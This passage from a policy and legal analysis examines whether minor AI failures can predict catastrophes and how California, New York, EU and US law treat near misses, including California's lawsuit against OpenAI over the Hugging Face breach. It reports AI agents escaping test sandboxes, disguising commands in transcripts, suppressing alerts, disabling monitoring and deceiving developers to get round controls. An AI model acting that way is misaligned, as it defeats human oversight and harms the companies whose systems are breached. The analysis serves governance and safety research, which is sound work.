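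AI is far from meeting the **stable system** condition, because models, their tools and their safeguards all change within months. The hundredfold difference OpenAI found between its test and product settings suggests that even the same model needs a separate estimate for each use.

**Near-complete detection** is possible in principle because developers can record every action their agents take, but in practice they have been slow to detect incidents. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false police tip about two months after a model sent it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Agents may also get better at hiding what they do. None of METR's 44 earlier cases involved effective tampering with transcripts, but by July some agents were disguising commands in their transcripts. On the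 blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

The final condition, **enough events**, is easy to meet for trivial failures and hard for serious ones. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models had reached real systems. That is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system, so the rate is almost meaningless. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. The Hugging Face breach could count as one event or 700, and because the agents influenced each other, it provides much less statistical information than 700 independent events.

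### Which catastrophes might have usable precursors?

The answer differs by type of catastrophe:

| Catastrophe | Possible precursors | How far they can be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Agents evading restrictions, hiding actions or gaining access they should not have | Good reasons to investigate or pause; no basis yet for a risk estimate |
| Major cyberattack | Accidental break-ins by agents, blocked misuse and smaller AI-assisted attacks | The best prospect for measurement, with frequent updating |
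| Biological misuse | Blocked requests and attempts to get round safeguards | Useful leads on particular people; a low count is not reassuring |

Cyberattacks are the most promising case for predicting catastrophic failures from minor ones, because they occur at many levels of severity and a small attack uses many of the same steps as a large one. Analysts could measure how often an intrusion spreads from one machine to a whole network, and might extrapolate from that to larger attacks. The estimate would still leave out an attacker who prepares in secret and strikes once.

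Minor failures are relevant warnings of loss of control, but nobody has observed them lead to catastrophe. If an agent hides its actions, its developer has a strong reason to stop and investigate. But a higher count of such incidents may reflect more risk, better monitoring or heavier use.

Regulators can learn very little about biological misuse from accidental AI failures. The final steps of such misuse take place in a laboratory, where the developer cannot see them, and one success could be catastrophic. Regulators would learn more from tests of what a model can teach a novice, and from hired experts' attempts to break its safeguards, than from counting incidents.

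### A study that could test the link

No study has followed minor failures across many models to check whether they predict serious ones. Researchers could run such a study for loss of control, and perhaps for cyberattacks, in four stages.

1. Before seeing any data, they would define a set of minor failures and a set of severe actions, such as disabling a monitor or copying a model to an outside server.
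2. For each new model from several developers, they would measure the rate of minor failures per comparable task in ordinary use. Independent reviewers would check a sample, including tasks on which the monitor had raised no alarm.
3. They would place the same model in realistic but sealed environments where it could attempt the severe actions without real consequences. They would use the results from earlier models to predict those from later ones.
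4. They would train copies of one model to commit fewer minor failures by different methods, and test whether the severe actions fell as well.

The fourth stage matters most for regulation. A correlation between minor and severe failures would help an inspector decide which models to examine, but only an experiment could show whether forcing down the number of minor failures also makes severe ones rarer or just makes that number less informative.

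The study would have to be large. If a model attempts a severe action in one of every 1,000 sealed runs and a change halves that rate, researchers would need about 40,000 runs of each version to expect 40 attempts before the change and 20 after it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Comparing models is harder because there are few of them. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 between the rates of minor and severe failures would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

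Researchers would also need more access than METR had at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR's investigators read transcripts and questioned staff at OpenAI, but they could not run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already cut off access to it.

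## How do current AI laws treat near misses?

Most AI laws require a developer to report an incident only after it has done serious harm. A nuclear operator must report the loss of a safety function even if the reactor never needed it, and a pilot in the EU must report a near collision, but an AI developer usually doesn't have to report a comparable event. The Hugging Face breach tested these laws in July 2026. California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report it to the state, but the company did notify the EU's AI regulator.

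### What developers must report in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Weight theft or tampering. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
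2. Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

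A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

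Only the deception clause covers a failure that has not yet harmed anyone. It does not cover a model that openly ignores its controls, or one that deceives a user or another company. The developer also has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, although stealing a model is an obvious first step towards misusing it.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains why waiting for harm is a particular problem with AI. A developer may see that someone has stolen its weights, or that a model has helped a user with a biological weapon, but the harm would occur outside its systems. The developer may learn of the harm too late, or never.

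SB 53 excludes testing only in its deception clause, and it has no general exemption for internal use. Incident reports must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could mention near misses, but the law does not require it.

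SB 53 requires frontier developers to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no penalty under SB 53 for ignoring it.

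California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review developers' incident reports, but it does not require anyone to investigate the incidents. Members of the public can also file reports, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

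### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

Neither statement explains how the office applied each clause, but three of the four are easy to rule out. Nobody died or was injured, which excludes the clauses on weights and loss of control. The damage was also far from catastrophic, which excludes a third.

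The deception clause is less clear. The law's text excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Some agents also disguised their commands, which could count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring.

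But the disguised commands that METR found were small trials, and the agents mainly wanted information about how the test was scored. The state would also have to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The officials' view is defensible, but the law's text does not require it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thinks it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold.

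This uncertainty matters because the developer is the first to judge whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk. If it decides the event did not, the state may never hear of it and so can't disagree. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state has since subpoenaed OpenAI, but by then OpenAI had itself disclosed the breach.

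### What OpenAI and California lawmakers want to change

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but the work was not finished. By September, he was arguing that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

The text of SB 1047 supports Wiener's claim. The bill would have required developers to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. There would still have been room to argue about whether a particular event had increased that risk.

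OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. This would clarify whether SB 53 applies to a model partway through training, which is unclear now because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

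OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident is conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would cover some near misses. But it would probably leave out most of the warnings at OpenAI in May and June, when agents were leaving each other messages and taking control of OpenAI's own software service. Reports of those warnings might have prompted someone to act before the breach.

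California has not changed SB 53's definition. Its legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI made its request. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), two of the bills that became law set up a framework for independent AI audits.

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would make incidents like the summer's losses of control reportable. The new deadlines would be 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act*, 2026). The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

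### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident, in Article 3(49), as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

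Near misses do not count as serious incidents under current AI laws, which require harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* treats violations of fundamental rights as a partial exception to this requirement. For example, an AI system that illegally rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity has caused a serious incident even if nobody can show that a particular applicant lost money.

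The Act sets different duties for two groups of companies. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. The duty covers systems on the EU market and tests in real-world conditions. It starts when the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must also investigate and, until it has told the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

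Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in 2025 that OpenAI has signed, fills that gap:

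| Result of the incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Models with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | Not listed separately | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement | 15 days |

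The Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for high-risk systems, and the Act applies the same ceiling to breaches of most provider duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, carried the Article 73 deadlines and fines over to Article 75, which covers AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

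Unlike the Act's definition, the code mentions near misses. A company that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses. A near miss can also be a reason to reassess a model's risks and update the risk report that the company gives the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore learn about a near miss, but only if a serious incident follows or the company decides that its earlier risk assessment no longer holds.

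### Was OpenAI obliged to tell the EU?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that doesn't prove the Act required it to, since a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

Whether the Act requires an incident to be reported could depend on chance. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. If the exclusion covers the research model, the duty to report may depend on that 5%. A breach carried out entirely by unreleased models would then be outside the Act, even if it did the same damage.

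The July breach was arguably not reportable at all. The agents took private code and credentials, and it is debatable whether that is "serious harm to property". The code's category for cyberattacks fits the breach much better, but a voluntary code cannot widen the definition in the Act.

Other parts of EU law support a broader duty. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents reached live servers, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model's life also begins with its main training run, not its release. No court has decided between these readings.

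*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that EU law does not require an outside investigation after a report to the AI Office, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Aviation has had outside investigations and industry-wide sharing of lessons for decades.

### How New York narrowed its definition

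New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. In June 2025 it approved a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered four kinds of event if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm:

- a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested
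- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

Sidhu and colleagues understate this version's reach when they describe it as tying safety incidents to the thresholds for critical harm. The four extra categories were precursors, and the first and third describe much of what happened at OpenAI.

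The final version of New York's Act replaced this definition with California's, so it covers the same narrow set of incidents. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The final version also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

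According to CSIS, Illinois's recently approved SB 315 requires outside evaluation of frontier models, a requirement that California and New York considered but dropped. Outside evaluators might find near misses that a developer has overlooked or has no duty to report, but an evaluation at one point in time cannot replace continuous reporting.

### Federal measures and other countries

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so federal agencies depend largely on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for pre-release testing. The government can learn from these tests what a model is able to do, but not what failures occurred during the company's own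 training and testing.

On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of a broader bill, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline creates no duties, but a federal reporting rule could eventually replace California's in practice, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. Companies could then choose to follow the federal rule, and breaking it would count as a violation of SB 53.

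Incident reporting is also weak in many other countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 45 relevant provisions in Australia's AI governance documents and 44 in the UK's, but only two in each country concerned serious incidents, compared with three of Israel's eight. The study used the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm, so even these provisions may not cover near misses.

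An opinion article in Independent Australia proposes that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses. Existing regulators would set the reporting thresholds for their own fields, and the institute would publish recurring lessons and alert regulators to patterns that cross sectors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries' reporting systems partly by whether they cover near misses. Its other criteria include official reporting channels, legal duties and published records of how authorities handled particular incidents.

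### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI recommends that AI laws require companies to report near misses, including those involving models in training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is that the public learned about this year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that were breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but those rules did not bring the incidents to light.

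The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, rules on what data developers must keep, and checks that developers have fixed the problems. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report promptly and fully.

SB 53's purpose supports the case for covering near misses. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use in future. They want California to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. If the aim is to gather evidence before a catastrophe, a rule triggered mostly by deaths and injuries will produce very little of it.

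One objection to requiring developers to report every near miss is the volume of reports. Suppose a developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a day, and a safeguard blocks a forbidden action in one task in 10,000. That developer alone would have to file 1,000 reports a day. By comparison, the NRC's precursor analysts reviewed 165 event reports in all of 2024.

The number of incidents depends heavily on the threshold. Anthropic found only four in 481 million transcripts when it looked for models that had reached real systems. A regulator could require an individual report of each event in which a model got past its last barrier. For attempts that safeguards blocked, it could require totals, along with the number of tasks.

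Vagueness is a more difficult problem. Wei and Heim found no consensus on what an AI incident is. A company facing a $1 million penalty needs to know which events to report, and "could have caused harm" covers a great many. But SB 53's existing test, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is also vague. A list of observable events would be clearer. It could include a model leaving its test environment, using credentials that nobody gave it or switching off a monitor. Regulators would have to update the list often, because new models fail in new ways.

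*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes a stricter test for when to alert others before any harm has occurred. There must be little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm if nobody acts, and no single organisation able to see both the danger and its results. This test suits emergencies but would exclude most events that are useful mainly for learning. The failed first escape attempt at OpenAI in May would not have met it.

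The third difficulty is confidentiality. A near-miss report may describe a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed, so a leak could help an attacker. California already keeps such reports out of public records, but this also prevents the developer's competitors from learning about the flaw. NASA removes identifying details from aviation reports, but this would work less well in frontier AI, which has so few developers that readers could often guess which one a report was about.

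These objections are good reasons to limit and define a near-miss duty, but none justifies waiting for an injury. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for stronger rules, with mandatory reporting modelled partly on nuclear power and aviation, but only after a model is deployed. Such a law could miss a breach that begins in a company's internal tests, as OpenAI's did.

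### Does any law go beyond a duty to report?

The four levels of legal weight were a duty to report, a trigger for closer oversight, an enforceable limit and evidence in a lawsuit. The table shows the first three for near misses alone. None of these laws gives near misses special status as evidence, so the ordinary rules of litigation apply to the fourth.

| Regime | Duty to report | Trigger for closer oversight | Enforceable limit |
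|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only some deception of the developer | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | None | None |
| EU, high-risk systems | None | None specific to near misses | None |
| EU, models with systemic risk | No separate duty; near misses may appear in other reports | Possible, at the AI Office's discretion | None |
| US federal law | None | None | None |
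| California, AB 1 (proposed) | Losses of control like those of summer 2026 | State emergency orders | None |

Among the laws already passed, only the EU's rules for general-purpose models clearly allow a regulator to go further. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, or can restrict the model's availability, even if nobody has been harmed. But the Act doesn't set a number or type of near misses that would oblige the AI Office to act, so this power has the same weakness as the FAA's power had before the Washington collision.

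SB 53 can also penalize a near miss indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and manage the risk of models getting around oversight, and they can be fined up to $1 million for not following it. Whether a company can be fined this way for its handling of a near miss therefore depends on what its framework commits it to do. For example, if the framework commits the company to stopping a test whenever an agent escapes, and staff let the test continue, the company has broken the law even if the escape did no harm.

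## Can a precursor carry legal weight beyond a duty to report?

Current evidence about AI failures is strong enough to justify closer oversight of a developer but too weak to support a legal cap on the number of failures. A court can also use earlier failures to decide what a company knew. US vehicle-safety law is the closest settled precedent, because since the 1970s US courts have let a regulator act on a pattern of broken parts before many people are hurt.

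### What it takes to open an investigation

Using a precursor to trigger oversight requires the least proof, since the immediate result is only an inspection or a demand for documents. The agency needs a statute authorizing the action and a sensible reason for choosing the company. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency with investigative powers may use them on mere suspicion, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. Inspectors normally need a warrant to enter business premises, but under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) they can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. A rule requiring inspection of any developer whose AI agent leaves its test environment would probably qualify as such a plan.

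Such a rule can be worthwhile despite many false alarms. If an inspection costs $200,000 and only one escape in 50 reveals a serious weakness, the agency would spend $10 million for each weakness it found. That may be a good price if the weakness could have led to a major cyberattack.

The Hugging Face breach attracted official scrutiny without any rule of this kind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Fifteen states also demanded transparency from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. But these officials chose to act, and only after the breach had become public, whereas a bad enough grade under the nuclear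 Action Matrix brings inspectors automatically.

### The truck wheels that kept breaking

In September 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader told the agency that later became NHTSA about an injury accident in which a wheel had failed on a General Motors (GM) pickup truck. The agency investigated. GM's records showed 53 failures, which the company blamed on owners overloading their trucks, often with camper bodies. GM offered to replace the wheels on trucks with campers or other special bodies. The agency then found 98 failures on ordinary trucks, and in November 1970 it ordered GM to warn the remaining owners. GM refused, and the government sued.

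The government gave the court statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures. Its statistician projected 1,503 failures if investigators had contacted every owner known to have reported one. GM had fitted about 810,000 of these wheels, so even the projected total meant that about one wheel in 540 failed.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Leventhal, 1975), known as the *Wheels* case, the federal appeals court for Washington, DC (the D.C. Circuit) held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes overloading and poor maintenance that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but the court excluded failures from ordinary age and wear. It rejected the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that only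 failures within the truck's official weight limits should count.

If a part is meant to last as long as the vehicle, the government can prove a defect from the number of failures without explaining their cause. The manufacturer can then try to prove that unforeseeable abuse caused them. The appeals court overturned the ruling against GM because there had been no trial on that question.

The federal trial court in Washington, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), read "significant" to mean any number that is more than trivial, even if it is a small share of the total. The low threshold suits a law that mainly required a warning to owners. Requiring the government to find the cause first would have left people driving on wheels that were known to break.

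### A dangerous part and almost no injuries

GM had never disputed that a broken wheel was dangerous. The next case concerned the pitman arm, a steering part that broke unusually often in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. This time the parties disagreed about whether the risk was unreasonable.

GM argued that the arms broke only in low-speed manoeuvres such as parking, when losing the steering was not dangerous. Its expert predicted that the failures would cause two injuries, one of them incapacitating, over the remaining life of the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road, and put the chance of a death below 1%. The trial judge found for GM.

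The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), relying on three undisputed facts. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of neighbouring model years, arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver lost control of the car when the arm failed. Those facts were enough to establish an "unreasonable risk of accidents", even though the government had not shown that anyone had been hurt.

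The majority's opinion is only a few sentences long. Leventhal's partial dissent explains the reasoning more fully, but it is not binding. Leventhal would have presumed that a systematic defect in a vital part is dangerous and let the manufacturer try to prove otherwise. Early in a car's life, this presumption would support an order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". Later, the manufacturer could use the car's record on the road as a defence, but it would have to gather that evidence properly. GM had relied on a lack of complaints, which Leventhal thought was not enough.

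The government did worse when a failure could have many causes. It claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 "X-cars" locked too early under braking and made the cars skid. Any car can skid, so a driver's report of a skid did not identify a defect the way a broken wheel did. GM won in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), where the D.C. Circuit distinguished this circumstantial evidence from the evidence in the two earlier cases.

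### What AI law lacks by comparison

A broken wheel is a distinct component that investigators can examine and count. An AI agent's escape depends on the model, its instructions, its tools and its environment, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference between test and product settings illustrates. A court would have to decide whether the defective component was the model or the whole arrangement. A skidding X-car poses a similar problem, although a full transcript of an agent's actions may give investigators much more evidence than a skid mark.

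A general-purpose model also has no settled normal use, whereas GM could point to the load limits in its owner's manual. The rule on foreseeable abuse would transfer well, since users predictably try to get around models' safeguards, and a developer could not dismiss those failures as misuse. It is less clear how to treat a test in which the developer itself has removed the safeguards. Vehicle-defect law protects people who own the vehicles or encounter them on the road, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model with no customers.

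The third gap is the lack of a recall power. Since 1974, US law has let the government make vehicle manufacturers repair safety defects as well as announce them. No US agency has a general power to restrict a dangerous AI model, as the European Commission does, or to order its developer to repair it. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers would be easier than recalling a truck, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

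In the steering case, the government could also compare sales of replacement arms with sales for neighbouring model years, which showed what was normal. These sales figures did not depend on complaints. An AI regulator would need failure rates for several models on similar tasks to make the same argument.

### Could the law cap the number of incidents?

An enforceable limit on precursors would go further than vehicle-defect law, because exceeding the limit would itself be a violation. For example, a regulator might allow a developer no more than five escapes from a controlled environment per million hours of agent use. This would be a performance standard, and Coglianese's work on such standards helps show what problems it would have.

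Coglianese distinguishes loosely specified standards from tightly specified ones. "Keep agents under adequate control" would be loose, leaving a developer unsure what it required. A numerical cap is tight, so a developer can check whether it has complied, but how well the rule works depends on the number and the definition behind it.

US law requires fair notice of what is forbidden. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside action against broadcasters because the regulator had not told them beforehand that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules. A cap on escapes would therefore have to specify whether a failed attempt counts, whether an agent has escaped if it misuses a service it was allowed to contact, and how to count agents that act together. OpenAI might have met the cap if a regulator counted the Hugging Face breach as one event, but if it counted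 all 700 agents, a developer with a million hours of use would have exceeded the cap 140 times over.

An agency would also need to explain how the cap relates to the harm it wants to prevent. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", which is less demanding than scientific proof. Courts defer to agencies on uncertain technical predictions, as the Supreme Court did that same year in a case about nuclear waste.

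An agency could probably justify its choice of event, since a model that gets out of human control must first get past the barriers around it. The numerical limit would be harder to justify. The NRC can tie its colour grades for inspection findings to estimated core damage frequencies, but nobody can say how much risk of an AI catastrophe five escapes per million hours would represent, or why the limit should not be 50.

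Some incident counts would fail even the easier part of this test. Under a cap on cheating, for example, the two versions of Anthropic's reward-hacking model would have counted as equally dangerous, although they differed greatly in their other misconduct. The National Academies are cautious about enforceable limits because of the same doubt.

If a legislature wrote the cap into a statute, courts would demand much less justification and might uphold even a poorly chosen number. The cap could still punish the wrong companies. The table shows how often this would happen by chance if escapes were independent. The safer developer has a true rate of four escapes per million hours, which is within the cap, and the more dangerous one has a true rate of eight.

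| Hours of agent use | Escapes allowed | Chance that the safer developer exceeds the cap | Chance that the more dangerous developer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 21% | 19% |
| 10 million | 50 | About 5% | Well below 1% |

More hours reduce the errors, but the chance of an escape in any given hour depends on what the agents are doing. A developer whose agents mostly book restaurants would meet the cap more easily than one that runs hacking tests, even with worse controls. If the regulator set separate caps for different tasks and levels of access, each category would contain fewer events, and chance would again decide many of the results. Agents that share what they learn would increase the errors further, because their escapes would come in clusters.

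### California's case against OpenAI

The third stronger use of a precursor is as evidence in a lawsuit. California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two legal claims, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight while it was breaking its own internal policies. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state generally must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. A court could therefore rule against OpenAI on this point without deciding how likely its models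 were to cause a catastrophe.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The complaint alleges that the testing threatens any computer or network connected to the internet. This claim is more forward-looking, since a court can order a company to remove a nuisance before it does more harm. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. Other courts have been more cautious about extending nuisance law to business risks. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing.

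According to the complaint, the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. To show that OpenAI knowingly took the risk, the state may have to prove that the company ignored those signs rather than missed them.

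The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. None of the 44 cases METR had collected earlier was as serious.

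Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted deceptive statements. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh, California courts counted individual deceptive communications, and the penalty came to about $302 million.

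OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its stronger safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state says OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

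OpenAI may not gain much by arguing that other companies have the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. If every major laboratory had seen agents misbehave in this way, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the breach was unforeseeable.

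The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on whether either claim can proceed. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), published a week after the filing, reports no later step in court.

### What earlier incidents can prove

Earlier incidents can show that a company had notice of a danger, meaning it knew or should have known about it. Suppose the brakes fail on three of a delivery company's vans in its own car park, and the company keeps its vans on the road. If a fourth van's brakes then fail and it hits a pedestrian, the company can't say it had no reason to check them. The three earlier failures don't show how likely the next one was to kill somebody, but the pedestrian doesn't need to prove that.

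US courts often admit earlier incidents more readily as evidence of notice than as evidence of a defect. A lawyer who uses them to prove a defect usually has to show that they happened in much the same way as the incident in the case, but to prove notice, it may be enough that they would have alerted a sensible company to the danger.

Ford's crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, but Ford sold the car anyway. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The tests supported the finding that Ford had consciously disregarded a known danger.

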